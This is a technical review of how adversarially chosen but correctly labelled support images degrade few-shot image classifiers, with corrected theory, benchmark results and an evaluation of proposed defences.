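In the last row, the boundary is exactly where it should be, but each side has the wrong label, so the classifier gets 97.7% of the queries wrong. Accuracy can therefore fall far below chance even when every training image is correctly labeled. Two unusual images can also give a good classifier (third row), because the result depends on whether the snail image lies to the left or right of the telephone image.

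In a pool of 400 snails and 400 telephones, about 1.4% of the snails, or five or six images, lie at 0.2 or above, and just as many telephones lie at −0.2 or below. A pair reverses the classifier whenever the snail lies to the right of the telephone. This happens in about 1 in 430 random pairs, or about 370 of the pool's 160,000 possible pairs.

The adversary can also reverse the prototypes with more images per class. The ten snails furthest to the right in such a pool average about +0.34, and the ten telephones furthest to the left average about −0.34, so the prototypes are still in the wrong order. This works up to about 23 images per class, but with ten random images per class, a reversal almost never happens. The ordinary tail of a class can therefore supply enough harmful images, so the success of Agarwal and colleagues' search at ten shots doesn't require mislabelled or abnormal ones.

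### Separable classes and single examples

Agarwal and colleagues attribute their results to the margins between classes, meaning the gaps between classes relative to their spread. On one CIFAR-FS test task, a linear classifier trained on the embeddings of all 400 pool images per class reached 94.3% accuracy. Given only the worst image from each of the five classes, MetaOptNet-SVM reached 2.9% on the same embeddings. A good linear boundary existed, but those five images led the classifier to a very different one. On a task made of classes that the network had seen in training, the two figures were 99.6% and 1.8%.

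They compared these embeddings with those of a network they had retrained to withstand bad support sets. On the training classes, the retrained network scored 99.4% even with the worst images the search found, and its clusters were the tightest and furthest apart. On the test task it scored only 5.7%, although its clusters there also look well separated. This fits the margin explanation, but the comparison relies on two-dimensional projections of four cases and does not measure how large a margin a classifier needs to be safe.

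### How much separation guarantees safety

A theorem by Agarwal and colleagues, their Theorem 4.1, is meant to supply such a margin. It assumes two classes whose embeddings form round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. The classifier sees one random image from each class and places its boundary halfway between them. As printed, the theorem sets the distance of each mean from the origin to

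|μ| = rσ, with r = d + √(2dt) + 2t for some t > 0.

It then guarantees an error of at most Φ(−r) with probability at least (1 − e^(−t))², where Φ(−r) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable falls below −r.

The statement can't be right as printed. The lowest possible error, achieved by a classifier given both exact means, is Φ(−|μ|/σ), which here is Φ(−r). A boundary based on two random images almost certainly does worse. The proof requires |μ| > 2rσ, but the statement omits the factor of 2.

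With the factor restored, the geometry follows from the triangle inequality. Draw a ball of radius rσ around each mean, and suppose that the support image a lies in the ball around μ and the support image b in the ball around −μ. Then for any query x in the ball around μ,

|x − a| ≤ |x − μ| + |μ − a| ≤ 2rσ,

|x − b| ≥ 2|μ| − |x − μ| − |b + μ| ≥ 2|μ| − 2rσ > 2rσ.

The query is closer to a, so the classifier labels it correctly. The same argument applies to the other ball. The boundary therefore cuts neither ball and lies at least rσ from each mean, so the error is at most Φ(−r).

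The proof has a second mistake in the remaining step, which is to choose r so that a random image probably lies inside its ball. In units of σ, an image's squared distance from its class mean is the sum of the squares of d standard Gaussian variables, so it follows a chi-square distribution with mean d. The distance is therefore about √d. The proof defines r as a distance but evaluates the chi-square distribution at r instead of r², which gives a radius of about d.

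The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the standard bound on this sum, due to Laurent and Massart:

Pr(|G|² ≥ d + 2√(dt) + 2t) ≤ e^(−t),

where G is a vector of d independent standard Gaussian variables. *Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) derives it by applying Markov's inequality to e^(λ|G|²), whose mean is (1 − 2λ)^(−d/2), with a suitable λ. A radius of r = √(d + 2√(dt) + 2t) is therefore enough, and this is never more than √d + √(2t). The separation that guarantees safety grows with √d, not with d.

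The difference is large for MetaOptNet, whose embeddings have 2,560 dimensions. With t = 3, which gives a probability of about 90%, the printed formula places each mean 2,690σ from the origin, or 5,380σ with the factor of 2. The corrected condition requires about 105σ.

The theorem covers two random images, but it can be extended to images chosen by an adversary with little extra separation. If the pool has 400 images per class, setting t = ln(800/0.05), or about 9.7, puts all 800 images inside their balls with 95% probability. The required distance rises only to 108σ, and at that distance none of the 160,000 possible pairs could produce a bad classifier.

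All of these conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The theorem doesn't cover classes that are closer together, so it doesn't show what Agarwal and colleagues take it to suggest, that a classifier will be sensitive to its support set unless the classes are this well separated. With known means, a distance of 2.33σ is enough for an error of 1%.

### How much separation random examples need

Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, give a formula for the average error with m random images per class. For queries from class a and a rival class b, the error is Φ(−SNR), where

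SNR = ½ (|Δ|² + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m) / √(1/(D_a m) + |Δ·U_b|²/m + |Δ·U_a|²).

R_a² and R_b² are the total variances of the two classes, and Δ is the distance between their centres in units of R_a. D_a is the effective number of dimensions in which class a varies. The last two terms measure how much each class varies along the line between the centres.

A wide gap between the centres reduces the error. If class a is more spread out than class b, the classifier is biased against a. A higher D_a also reduces the error, because the same total variance then spreads over more directions and less of it can line up with the errors in the prototypes. The last term doesn't shrink with more support images, because it describes how the queries vary. Li and colleagues compared the formula with one-, two- and five-shot tests on pairs of ImageNet classes, using a standard convolutional network, and found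 a good match.

For the theorem's round clouds with 2,560 dimensions, the formula gives a one-shot error of 1% when each mean is about 8σ from the origin. The formula includes only the dominant terms, and adding the remaining noise terms raises the distance to about 10σ. That is far less than 105σ, but it is enough only when the training images are drawn at random. Under the same model, training on the worst pair from a pool of 400 images per class would lower accuracy at 10σ from 99% to roughly 70%.

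| Aim, with 2,560 dimensions | Distance of each mean from the origin |
|---|---|
| Error of 1%, both means known | 2.33σ |
| Average error of 1%, one random image per class | about 10σ |
| Near-zero error for 90% of random pairs, guaranteed | about 105σ |
| Near-zero error for every pair in a pool of 400 per class, guaranteed with 95% probability | about 108σ |

### Variation in directions that don't separate the classes

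In real embeddings, a class varies more in some directions than in others. In *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026) trained networks on miniImageNet with four methods that use no labels. They measured the variance of a class along the line between two class means, divided by the squared distance between the means. During training, this ratio fell from between 0.5 and 2 to between about 1/8 and 1/32, while the variance in other directions stayed large.

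The ratio in the snail and telephone example is 1/16, in the middle of that range. By this measure, the two classes are about as well separated as an average pair of classes in a modern self-supervised network, yet the pool contains hundreds of image pairs that reverse the classifier. The comparison is rough because real classes may not have Gaussian tails and some pairs of classes are much closer than average.

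Variation in other directions can also make the classifier worse, because it can't learn from one image per class which directions to ignore. Suppose the example has a second dimension, brightness, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5 in both classes. The snail image is at (−2, 5) and the telephone image is at (2, −5), so each is average for its class on the first axis and only one standard deviation from average in brightness. The resulting classifier mostly separates bright images from dark ones, and its accuracy is 56%. With 400 training images per class, it would reach about 97%, because the differences in brightness would nearly cancel out.

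Neither image would look odd to someone checking the support set, which may explain why the worst sets Agarwal and colleagues show look mostly normal. But a misleading brightness difference pushes accuracy towards chance, not below it. To go far below chance, the adversary has to choose images that reverse the classes along the line that separates them, and preferably match in everything else.

Such matches are very rare in a round cloud with 2,560 dimensions, because any two images differ mainly in irrelevant directions. The worst pair from a pool of 400 per class could reduce accuracy on a two-class task to about 50%, but hardly any lower. MetaOptNet-SVM's accuracy of 2.9% on five classes is far below chance. This suggests that the variation within its classes is concentrated in a few directions, and that the theorem's model therefore describes these embeddings poorly even after the corrections.

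Luthra and colleagues also prove an upper bound on few-shot error whose main term is four times their ratio. With pretrained networks such as DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP, the bound closely tracked the measured error on pairs of miniImageNet classes. However, the bound requires at least ten images per class, and it limits only the average error over random support sets, not the error on a deliberately chosen set.

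One-shot results with strong pretrained networks can vary widely even without an adversary. In *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small DINOv2 model on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. The 95% interval for a single one-shot task ran from below 50% to above 80%. They attribute this to the random choice of training images and note that changing a single image can change the result substantially. Fine-tuning is also partly random, so the images may not account for the whole range.

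### Viewpoint and image quality

The geometry doesn't show what is in the harmful images, so Basu and colleagues used two datasets that describe how each image was taken. For each query set, they used FastDiffSel to select a difficult support set and ran it in reverse to select an easy one. Each support set had five classes with five images per class.

CURE-OR contains photographs of 100 objects from five controlled viewpoints. Basu and colleagues drew 200 query sets of front and back views from it, with ten images per class. Side views made up most of the difficult support sets.

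ORBIT contains videos of 486 objects that blind people filmed with their phones. Its labels record whether a frame is blurred, badly framed, too dark, too bright, partly blocked or taken from an awkward viewpoint. Basu and colleagues again drew 200 query sets, this time at random, and compared how often each problem occurred in the support set and in the queries. The difference was larger for difficult support sets than for easy ones.

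They also built tasks by hand, without any search, and tested a vision transformer on 600 tasks of each type.

| Dataset | Queries | Matching support set | Mismatched support set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE-OR | one type of view (front or back, side, or top) | the same type of view | a different type of view |
| ORBIT, clutter | uncluttered frames | uncluttered frames | cluttered frames |
| ORBIT, quality | frames without problems | ordinary random frames | frames with at least one problem |
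| MS-COCO (everyday scenes) | one object in the image | one or two objects | more than three objects |

Average accuracy was lower with the mismatched support sets. Nobody searched for these sets, so selecting a few extreme images can't explain the drop. A mismatch in ordinary properties of photographs is therefore enough to lower accuracy.

### Unusual images or mismatched queries

A support set can fail because its images are unusual for their class, or because the queries are a different kind of image. In the reversed example, the support images and queries came from the same distribution, but the adversary picked the support images from its tails. A random set of the same size would almost always have worked well, and a larger random set even better.

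Even typical training images can produce a bad classifier if they differ systematically from the query images. Suppose that side views have the same spread as front views but lie 2 units further to the right, so that side-view snails average 0 and side-view telephones average 4. Any large set of side views puts the boundary at 2, and adding more side views would not move it. The classifier then gets 97.7% of side-view queries right, but it mislabels half of the front-view telephones, and its accuracy on front views is only 75%.

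Agarwal and colleagues' results belong to the first kind. Their random split gave the pool and the queries the same distribution, so only the selection could make the support set unusual. In the CURE-OR search, Basu and colleagues built a mismatch into the task, because the pool contained views that the queries lacked. Their ORBIT search falls in between. Its queries were random frames, so a support set full of unusual frames would differ from them whether or not that difference caused the errors.

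The hand-built tasks don't fully separate the two causes either. On ORBIT and MS-COCO, the mismatched support sets also contain worse training images, since a blurred or crowded photograph shows the object less clearly. Basu and colleagues didn't test blurred support images with blurred queries, which would show whether blur itself harms the classifier. CURE-OR comes closer to separating the causes, because front views are the mismatched set when the queries are side views. But the published average combines all the viewpoints, so it doesn't show whether front views harm the classifier as much as side views.

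Some viewpoints may cause trouble in both ways. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) examines accidental viewpoints, where the camera angle hides an object's three-dimensional shape, and finds that vision models of different designs encode them consistently. A telephone seen edge-on could be an example. This view of a telephone is unusual, may be missing from the queries, and shows little of what distinguishes a telephone from other thin objects.

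If unusual images do much of the harm, choosing typical ones should help, and there is good evidence that it does. *Active Learning on a Budget* (2022) tested ways of choosing which images people should label, with an average of one to ten labelled images per class in each round. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 100-class part of ImageNet, a method that picks typical images beat random choice by a large margin. None of the other methods beat random choice, and some did worse. However, picking typical images can't repair a mismatch, because the most typical images in a pool of side views are still side views.

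## Whether bad training sets carry over to other models

A training set of side views would probably lower the accuracy of any model that has to recognise front views, but an image that one network happens to embed in the wrong place might affect only that network. If most bad sets are like the side views, researchers can search once, publish the sets and test every later model on them; otherwise they have to search again for each new model.

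Agarwal and colleagues searched for bad support sets separately for each of their six learners. They found some for every learner, but did not show that the learners share them.

### Difficulty that models share

Arnold, Dhillon and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Sampling over Episode Difficulty*, measured how much models agree on which random episodes are hard. They drew 10,000 five-way, one-shot episodes from miniImageNet and defined an episode's difficulty as the model's loss on its queries. They trained a four-layer network as a prototypical network with each of two distance measures, with MAML, and with ANIL, a variant of MAML that adapts only the last layer. The rank correlation of episode difficulty was above 0.65 for every pair of the four resulting models. The correlation between a four-layer and a 12-layer network trained in the same way ranged from 0.49 for ANIL to 0.72 for prototypes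 with cosine similarity.

The models clearly agree somewhat, but these episodes differ in their classes as well as their support images, and five similar dog breeds are hard for any model to tell apart. Basu and colleagues grouped five-way, five-shot tasks from tieredImageNet, a larger benchmark drawn from ImageNet, by how similar the classes were. With random support images, accuracy was 62.7% in the quarter of tasks with the least similar classes and 42.0% in the quarter with the most similar. When FastDiffSel chose the images, these figures fell to 33.1% and 24.3%. Since the classes alone changed accuracy by about 21 points with random support images, they may explain much of the agreement that Arnold and colleagues found. A test of transfer has to draw the classes in the usual way and select only the images.

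### A benchmark chosen against one model

Basu and colleagues built such a test, Hard-Meta-Dataset++, which contains 2,400 tasks, 200 from each of twelve datasets. Nine of the datasets come from Meta-Dataset. The researchers left out its tenth, ImageNet, so that they could test networks pretrained on it. The other three are ORBIT, CURE-OR and ObjectNet, which has 50,000 photographs of 313 objects with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. The researchers used FastDiffSel to choose every support set against the same model, the small DINO transformer from the comparison with greedy search.

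The tasks from Meta-Dataset take their classes and numbers of images from its ordinary sampler, so lower accuracy must come mainly from the choice of support images. As a check, Basu and colleagues drew 10,000 random tasks and kept the 200 with the lowest accuracy. These 200 had more classes than the adversarially selected tasks, so having many classes is not the main reason those selected tasks are hard.

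They then tested 13 pretrained networks, adapting each one with prototypes and with full fine-tuning. Accuracy on the Meta-Dataset part was roughly 20 to 30 points lower than on random tasks, whichever network and method they used. On a version with five classes and five images per class, the drop was about 30 points. The chosen images harmed many networks that had not been used to select them, whereas the altered pixels in Oldewage and colleagues' experiments did much less damage to a second network.

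Some bad training sets may carry over to other models because any network that pays attention to background or lighting could make mistakes on them. In one aircraft task with 21% accuracy, every support image of one class shows a plane in the sky, while the queries show that class on the ground. In a traffic sign task with 15% accuracy, the support images of one class are almost completely dark.

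In an appendix, Basu and colleagues repeated the selection with four other base models, using 600 tasks per dataset. DeiT is a vision transformer trained on labelled images. The last column is the plain average over all ten datasets in Meta-Dataset, including ImageNet.

| Model used for the selection | Traffic signs | ImageNet | Aircraft | Quick Draw | Flowers | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
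| Small transformer, DINO | 11.4 | 30.5 | 29.7 | 8.2 | 83.5 | 38.7 |
| Larger transformer, DINO | 11.9 | 31.3 | 28.8 | 9.1 | 83.9 | 39.0 |
| Larger transformer, CLIP | 13.4 | 35.4 | 29.1 | 13.1 | 84.1 | 41.1 |
| Small transformer, DeiT | 14.2 | 34.1 | 30.1 | 11.3 | 83.4 | 40.6 |
| Larger transformer, DeiT | 12.3 | 33.2 | 31.3 | 13.2 | 83.6 | 40.7 |

The appendix does not name the model that produced these accuracies. If the small DINO transformer produced all of them, training sets selected to make CLIP do badly hurt DINO almost as much as sets selected to make DINO do badly. If each model was instead trained on the sets selected against it, CLIP does nearly as badly as DINO. The first reading seems more likely, because five networks with such different training would rarely score within about five points of one another on all ten datasets.

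Even if FastDiffSel's sets transfer well, sets found by greedy search may not. FastDiffSel takes only one step, so it has little opportunity to exploit one network's peculiarities. Greedy search might find sets that do more damage to the model under attack and less to others, but neither Agarwal and colleagues nor Basu and colleagues report comparing the two methods this way.

### Which models lost the most

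Full fine-tuning generally lost more accuracy than prototypes did. A larger vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the full version of ImageNet, was the strongest network on random tasks. On the selected tasks, it lost about 30 points with fine-tuning and about 20 with prototypes. This is surprising because FastDiffSel computes its loss with prototypes, so it should hurt them most. Basu and colleagues also chose the learning rate for fine-tuning on a few tasks from the hard benchmark, which gave it some advantage. Fine-tuning may lose more because it changes the embeddings as well as the classifier. If all the training images of one type of plane show it in the sky, the network can learn to rely on the sky even more.

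CLIP did better on the adversarially selected tasks than its results on random tasks would suggest. Basu and colleagues used only its image encoder, so class names could not help. The larger CLIP encoder ranked sixth on random tasks from Meta-Dataset but first on the selected ones with fine-tuning. On the version with five classes and five images per class, it came first with fine-tuning and second with prototypes. It also led by more than 15 points on ObjectNet and more than 4 on CURE-OR with prototypes, although a transformer trained on ImageNet did best on ORBIT.

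Basu and colleagues suggest that training on images with text may make a network more robust. The result may also depend on which model FastDiffSel attacked. Of the 13 networks, only the two CLIP encoders had not learned from ImageNet or ImageNet-21k. The other eleven shared training images with the attacked model, so they may also have shared more of its weaknesses.

Model rankings can change on hard tasks even when nobody selects the tasks against a particular model. *On Hard Episodes in Meta-Learning* (2021) reports that deeper prototypical networks beat four-layer ones on average on miniImageNet, but not on the hardest episodes. CLIP's rise in the rankings could therefore reflect a real advantage. Choosing the sets against CLIP and ranking all 13 networks again would help separate the two explanations.

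Basu and colleagues further trained four of the networks, three pretrained with DINO and one with labels, as prototypical networks on episodes from ImageNet. All four still lost about 20 to 30 points. They conclude that better robustness may need new algorithms. But the attacked model had the same further training, which probably made these networks more like it. The result is therefore weaker evidence about meta-training in general than it would be if the sets had come from an unrelated model.

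### Why a fixed set understates the risk

Let S_A be the support set chosen against model A. For any other model B and the same pool and queries,

min_S accuracy_B(S) ≤ accuracy_B(S_A),

because S_A is only one of the sets that could be used to train B. B's accuracy on a fixed benchmark is therefore an upper limit on its worst-case accuracy, and the true worst case may be far lower.

The one-dimensional example with snails centred at −2 and telephones at +2 shows how large the gap can be. Suppose two models embed most images identically, including a telephone support image at −0.2, but differ on two snail photographs. Model A places a snail seen from behind at 0.2 and a snail in shadow at −2, and model B swaps these two positions.

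| Snail image in the support set | Accuracy of model A | Accuracy of model B |
|---|---|---|
| Seen from behind | 2.3% | 90.7% |
| In shadow | 90.7% | 2.3% |

A benchmark chosen to make model A fail would contain the snail seen from behind. Model B would score 90.7% and look far more robust than A, although the two are equally fragile. A model can rank first on a fixed set and still fail completely on a set chosen against it.

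Real models agree more than these two do. Suppose two models each average 69% accuracy with a standard deviation of 10 points, and their accuracies follow a joint Gaussian distribution with correlation r. A training set that lowers the first model's accuracy by 64 points, to 5%, lowers the second's by 64r points on average. The second model would then score about 37% if r is 0.5 and about 24% if r is 0.7. It would still have its own worst sets, as bad as the first model's. These values of r are close to the ends of the range that Arnold and colleagues found between network sizes. Their correlations also reflect the classes and queries, so the correlation for support images alone could be quite different.

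The inequality also means that low accuracy is more informative than high accuracy. If a new model scores 10% after training on a set chosen against an old one, no further search is needed to show that it can fail with real, correctly labelled images. High accuracy could mean that the new model is robust, or only that its bad training sets differ from the old model's.

Choosing sets against several models at once might make a benchmark last longer. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) does something similar by altering pixels to build one perturbation that works across many images, tasks and versions of CLIP. At each step, it picks suitable models to optimise against from a larger collection. The perturbations transfer better as the number of these models grows, but it is unknown whether the same is true of sets of unaltered images. No one seems to have published an adversarial selection of support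 images against CLIP-type models, DINO-type models or multimodal chat models in 2025 or 2026, so the 2023 results remain the closest evidence for current systems.

### Models that already know the classes

A current chat model may already be able to recognize the classes it is supposed to learn, in which case the examples matter less. *Gradient-Free Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision Models via Agentic Coding* (Islam, 2026) tested this in November 2026 with Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model that accepts images and text. The model was given a cropped image of one object and had to name its class. It was also given the class names alone, the names with five example crops per class, or the same examples with arbitrary group labels in place of the names. The examples were chosen at random. The table gives percent accuracy averaged over three seeds.

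| Images | Names only | Names and examples | Examples, names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sedan models | 99.7 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| Gulls and terns | 80.0 | 81.1 | 84.4 |
| Cat breeds | 94.7 | 98.3 | 98.6 |
| Airliner variants | 93.3 | 96.1 | 97.2 |
| Ships in satellite images | 40.8 | 46.7 | 40.6 |
| Cell lines (LIVECell) | 15.6 | 45.6 | 32.1 |

In the first four rows, the examples add between 0.3 and 3.6 points to the model's accuracy from names alone. Islam attributes most of the accuracy to what the model learned about these datasets in pretraining. A prototype classifier has no information about a cat breed except its support images, so one odd photograph can shift the prototype for the whole class. Claude already associates the breed's name with its appearance, so five more photographs add little information.

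That limits how much good examples can help, but bad ones could still lower accuracy. Accuracy would stay near the names-only level if the model relied on its prior knowledge whenever an example looked wrong. If the model gave more weight to the examples, accuracy could fall below that level, as it did for many of the adapted biomedical models Kang and colleagues tested in the worst fifth of random one-shot draws. Islam's results are averages over random examples, so they can't show which of these Claude would do with examples chosen to mislead it.

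LIVECell consists of microscope images of different cell lines. The model's accuracy is close to chance when it is given only the class names, and adding five example images per class raises it by 30 points. Most of the model's ability on this task therefore comes from the examples rather than prior knowledge, so an adversary who chose them would have much more room to lower accuracy. The names still help when the model has examples, since hiding them lowers accuracy by 13.5 points.

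The examples don't always matter this much when the classes are unfamiliar. On the satellite images of ships, the model does poorly when given just the class names, but random examples add only 5.9 points. Perhaps the crops show too little detail for five of them to be useful.

With the class names hidden, Claude still gets at least 84% on the first four datasets, but even when the classes are familiar, it can identify the groups only from the examples. It might recognise a cat breed in the crops and use prior knowledge of that breed, or it might match each query to the most similar example. If it matches by similarity, an adversary could mislead it with an unrepresentative crop, much as such a crop misleads a prototype classifier.

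Networks such as DINOv3 don't take class names, so the labelled images always define the classes. Islam tested methods inside the class head of a detector built on DINOv3. With five images per class, they correctly classified between 24% and 73% of the objects they found in the four familiar datasets. Claude correctly classified 80% to 100% of the crops it was given. But each of Claude's answers took one to three seconds and cost about half a cent to three cents, while the detector's edited head needed 6.4 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor. For large numbers of images, that difference is a strong reason to keep using classifiers that depend entirely on their support sets.

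## Attempts to make few-shot classifiers less sensitive to the examples

Developers can make few-shot classifiers less sensitive to the examples by changing the model, and users can do so by changing how they assemble the support set. Researchers have tried both approaches, but mostly with random support sets. Only a few experiments have tested a remedy on support sets chosen to lower accuracy.

### Training on the worst sets

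Adversarial training, a standard way to protect a network against altered images, trains the network on the most damaging alterations. Agarwal and colleagues applied the same idea to support sets. After normal training, they trained R2D2 and both versions of MetaOptNet for another 60 epochs of 1,000 episodes at a tenth of the learning rate. During this training, they used three passes of their greedy search to pick the images from the training classes that most harmed the current model.

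Anyone repeating the experiment has to decide whether the harmful images belong in the support set, as the main text says, or serve as queries, as the appendix says. They also have to choose the size of the training pools. These were probably smaller than the 400 images per class used for testing, because 60,000 searches at the speed given for MetaOptNet-SVM would take about a year on one graphics processor.

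After retraining, they searched for the worst one-shot support sets again. The table gives the mean accuracy with those sets, in percent.

| Dataset | Learner | Training classes, before | Training classes, after | New classes, before | New classes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | R2D2 | 13.83 | 46.34 | 6.14 | 6.76 |
| CIFAR-FS | MetaOptNet-Ridge | 77.75 | 90.08 | 5.17 | 5.38 |
| CIFAR-FS | MetaOptNet-SVM | 9.74 | 93.47 | 5.27 | 4.97 |
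| FC100 | R2D2 | 8.95 | 45.01 | 6.13 | 6.44 |
| FC100 | MetaOptNet-Ridge | 14.27 | 79.67 | 5.44 | 5.47 |
| FC100 | MetaOptNet-SVM | 18.05 | 90.37 | 5.29 | 6.08 |

The search could barely lower the retrained MetaOptNet-SVM's accuracy on the training classes, but retraining made no real difference to any learner on new classes, which are what few-shot classifiers are meant to handle.

A class is robust to the choice of examples when the network embeds all of its images close together and far from other classes. During training, the network can learn from the labels which images belong together, separately for each of the 60 or 64 classes. To make a new class robust, it would have to learn something more general, such as which differences between two photographs never change what they show. The results suggest that it learned only the groupings for the training classes.

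MetaOptNet-Ridge supports this reading. On CIFAR-FS, before it had trained on any harmful sets, its worst-case accuracy was 77.75% on the training classes but 5.17% on new classes. Robustness on the training classes is therefore a poor predictor of robustness on new ones.

The training-class figures may also overstate the improvement. CIFAR-FS has 600 images per class, and the pool and queries together use all 600, so the test images include those the network trained on. Some of the improvement could come from memorizing individual images. A test with unseen images of the training classes would show how much. Adversarial training on thousands of classes might also carry over better than training on 64, but these experiments can't show whether it would.

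### Keeping the fine-tuned network stable

Fu and colleagues start from the bias-variance decomposition, which splits a classifier's expected error into squared bias plus variance. Bias is the error that remains on average because the model is too simple for the task, and variance is the error from reacting too strongly to the particular training set. Updating more of the network lowers bias but usually raises variance, so Fu and colleagues combine three techniques to lower both.

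The first attempt, adaptability calibration, is partial fine-tuning. It trains only the output layer and the last block of the network on the support set and freezes the earlier layers.

The second, stability regularisation, penalises changes to what the network already knows. If f is the original network and f̂ the fine-tuned one, the loss is

L = L_C + 0.1 · L_S, with L_S(x) = −f(x) · f̂(x) / (|f(x)| |f̂(x)|),

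where L_C is the usual classification loss on the support images. L_S is lowest when both networks embed an image x in the same direction. The images x come from the original training classes, 256 at a time, and need no labels.

The third attempt is an ensemble. Fu and colleagues split the original training images into four parts, because a one-shot support set is too small to split among several models. They train four models on the same support set, each with a different part in L_S, and average the predictions.

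The table shows results on miniImageNet as the measures are added one by one. WRN-28-10 is the larger of the two networks. ACC1 is the worst-episode accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Network | What adapts | Mean, 1 shot | σ, 1 shot | ACC1, 1 shot | Mean, 5 shots | ACC1, 5 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | output layer only | 67.86 | 9.89 | 37.58 | 84.57 | 58.66 |
| WRN-28-10 | and last block | 67.36 | 9.79 | 36.80 | 85.53 | 60.54 |
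| WRN-28-10 | with stability loss | 69.38 | 9.71 | 40.52 | 85.87 | 63.20 |
| WRN-28-10 | with ensemble | 69.59 | 9.64 | 40.52 | 85.97 | 63.48 |
| ResNet-18 | output layer only | 59.53 | 9.99 | 30.42 | 73.61 | 44.54 |
| ResNet-18 | and last block | 60.09 | 10.13 | 25.60 | 78.58 | 45.86 |
| ResNet-18 | with stability loss | 62.33 | 10.27 | 32.00 | 79.02 | 46.14 |
| ResNet-18 | with ensemble | 62.76 | 10.16 | 32.78 | 79.23 | 46.14 |

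Partial fine-tuning on its own helps at five shots but lowers ACC1 at one shot. The stability loss more than offsets this drop, adding 3.7 points to ACC1 on the larger network and 6.4 on the smaller. It works almost as well when L_S contains unrelated images. With photographs of flowers, cars or textures, the smaller network's one-shot ACC1 was between 30.9% and 32.3%. The ensemble adds little. On CIFAR-FS, it raised the one-shot mean from 74.00% to 74.85% but lowered ACC1 from 36.54% to 34.96%.

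However, the method seems to work for a different reason than intended. The stability loss is meant to reduce the spread between episodes, but σ hardly changes on the larger network and rises slightly on the smaller one. Much of the improvement in the worst episodes comes from a higher mean.

The theory doesn't strictly predict a smaller spread in accuracy. In the decomposition, variance describes how the prediction for a single image changes between training sets, and those changes can cancel out over many images, leaving accuracy steady. Fu and colleagues equate this variance with σ², the variance of accuracy across episodes. If they were equal, removing the spread completely would still raise the mean by only one point, since a mean of 67.86% and a σ of 9.89 points give an error of 0.32 and a σ² of about 0.01.

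All these episodes were drawn at random, and stability may not help against a search. R2D2 and MetaOptNet don't change their embeddings during adaptation, so L_S would already be at its minimum, yet their worst-case one-shot accuracy under search was still about 5%. Stable embeddings would preserve any mistakes in the original network, such as placing a snail among the telephones.

### Anchoring predictions to class names

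A model that links images and text has a source of information that an adversary who picks images can't touch. Kang and colleagues build PARA around this. It computes two sets of class scores for every query. The scores z⁰ compare the query with text descriptions of the classes and never depend on the support set. The scores zˢ come from an image encoder that has adapted to the support images. PARA standardises both sets and moves from the first towards the second:

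z = z⁰ + η (zˢ − z⁰).

With η at 0, the support set has no influence, and with η at 1, the text scores drop out, although zˢ itself still uses prototypes that include the text. PARA calculates η from two properties of each class in the original, unadapted embedding space. The discrepancy δ is one minus the cosine similarity between the average direction of the support images and the class's text. The agreement φ is the squared length of the sum of the K image embeddings, divided by K. Since every embedding has length 1, this works out as

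φ = 1 + (K − 1) s,

where s is the average similarity between two different support images of the class. The step size is then

η = 0.9 × the average over classes of δφ / (1 + δφ).

If the images of a class are dissimilar, s is low, φ stays small, and PARA takes a smaller step away from the text. The table shows the step when every class has the same values.

| Images per class | Similarity between them, s | Agreement φ | Discrepancy δ | Step η |
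|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 1 | none | 1 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |

With one image per class, there is no second image to compare it with, so φ is always 1 and can't reveal a bad choice. Only δ varies, and it gives an image more influence the farther the image is from its class's text. That makes sense if the text describes the class badly, but it also gives more influence to unrepresentative images, which should get less. With four images per class, an adversary could choose four that resemble each other and differ from the text, such as four side views, and get the largest step in the table.

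The text gives some protection at one shot. As long as no image points away from its own text, δ is at most 1 and η at most 0.45, so the text scores keep at least 55% of the weight. With five classes, standardised scores for two classes can differ by at most √10, or 3.16. If the text scores put the right class ahead of every rival by more than 3.16 η / (1 − η), no support set with that step can change the answer. The required lead is 1.36 for a step of 0.30 and 2.59 for a step of 0.45. The largest possible lead is 2.5, so nothing is guaranteed at a step of 0.45.

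Kang and colleagues removed one part of PARA at a time to see what each contributes. The table gives the resulting accuracies, averaged over their eleven medical datasets and five shot counts. CVaR20 again covers the worst fifth of random draws.

| Version | Mean | CVaR20 |
|---|---|---|
| Full PARA | 66.95 | 62.41 |
| No text in the prototypes | 66.66 | 61.70 |
| Fixed step of 0.5 | 64.78 | 60.17 |
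| Adapted scores only | 64.98 | 57.75 |

Mixing in the text scores adds 2 points to the mean and 4.7 to CVaR20, so it helps most when support sets are bad. It lowers accuracy when the text scores are weak. On CHMNIST, a set of microscope images of tissue, the text scores alone classify 30.43% of images correctly, and mixing them in lowers one-shot accuracy from 63.56% with the adapted scores alone to 51.18%. The loss shrinks to about 3 points at 16 shots.

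Another way to anchor a classifier is to penalise its distance from the text during training. *Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds a term λ|w − t|² for each class, where w is the class's weight vector and t is its text embedding. A penalty alone does not guarantee stability. CLAP also restricts how far its weights move from the text, but it had the lowest one-shot CVaR20 of the 13 methods Kang and colleagues compared.

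### Guarantees against a limited number of bad images

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack of a given size can change a prediction. Lai and colleagues offer one for CLIP, called LeFCert. For each class, it measures the distance from the query to every support image, sorts the distances, and drops the M largest and M smallest. It treats the distances between the support images and the class name the same way. The class with the lowest score R wins, where

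R = (sum of the remaining query distances) + λ × (average remaining distance from images to name) × (distance from query to name).

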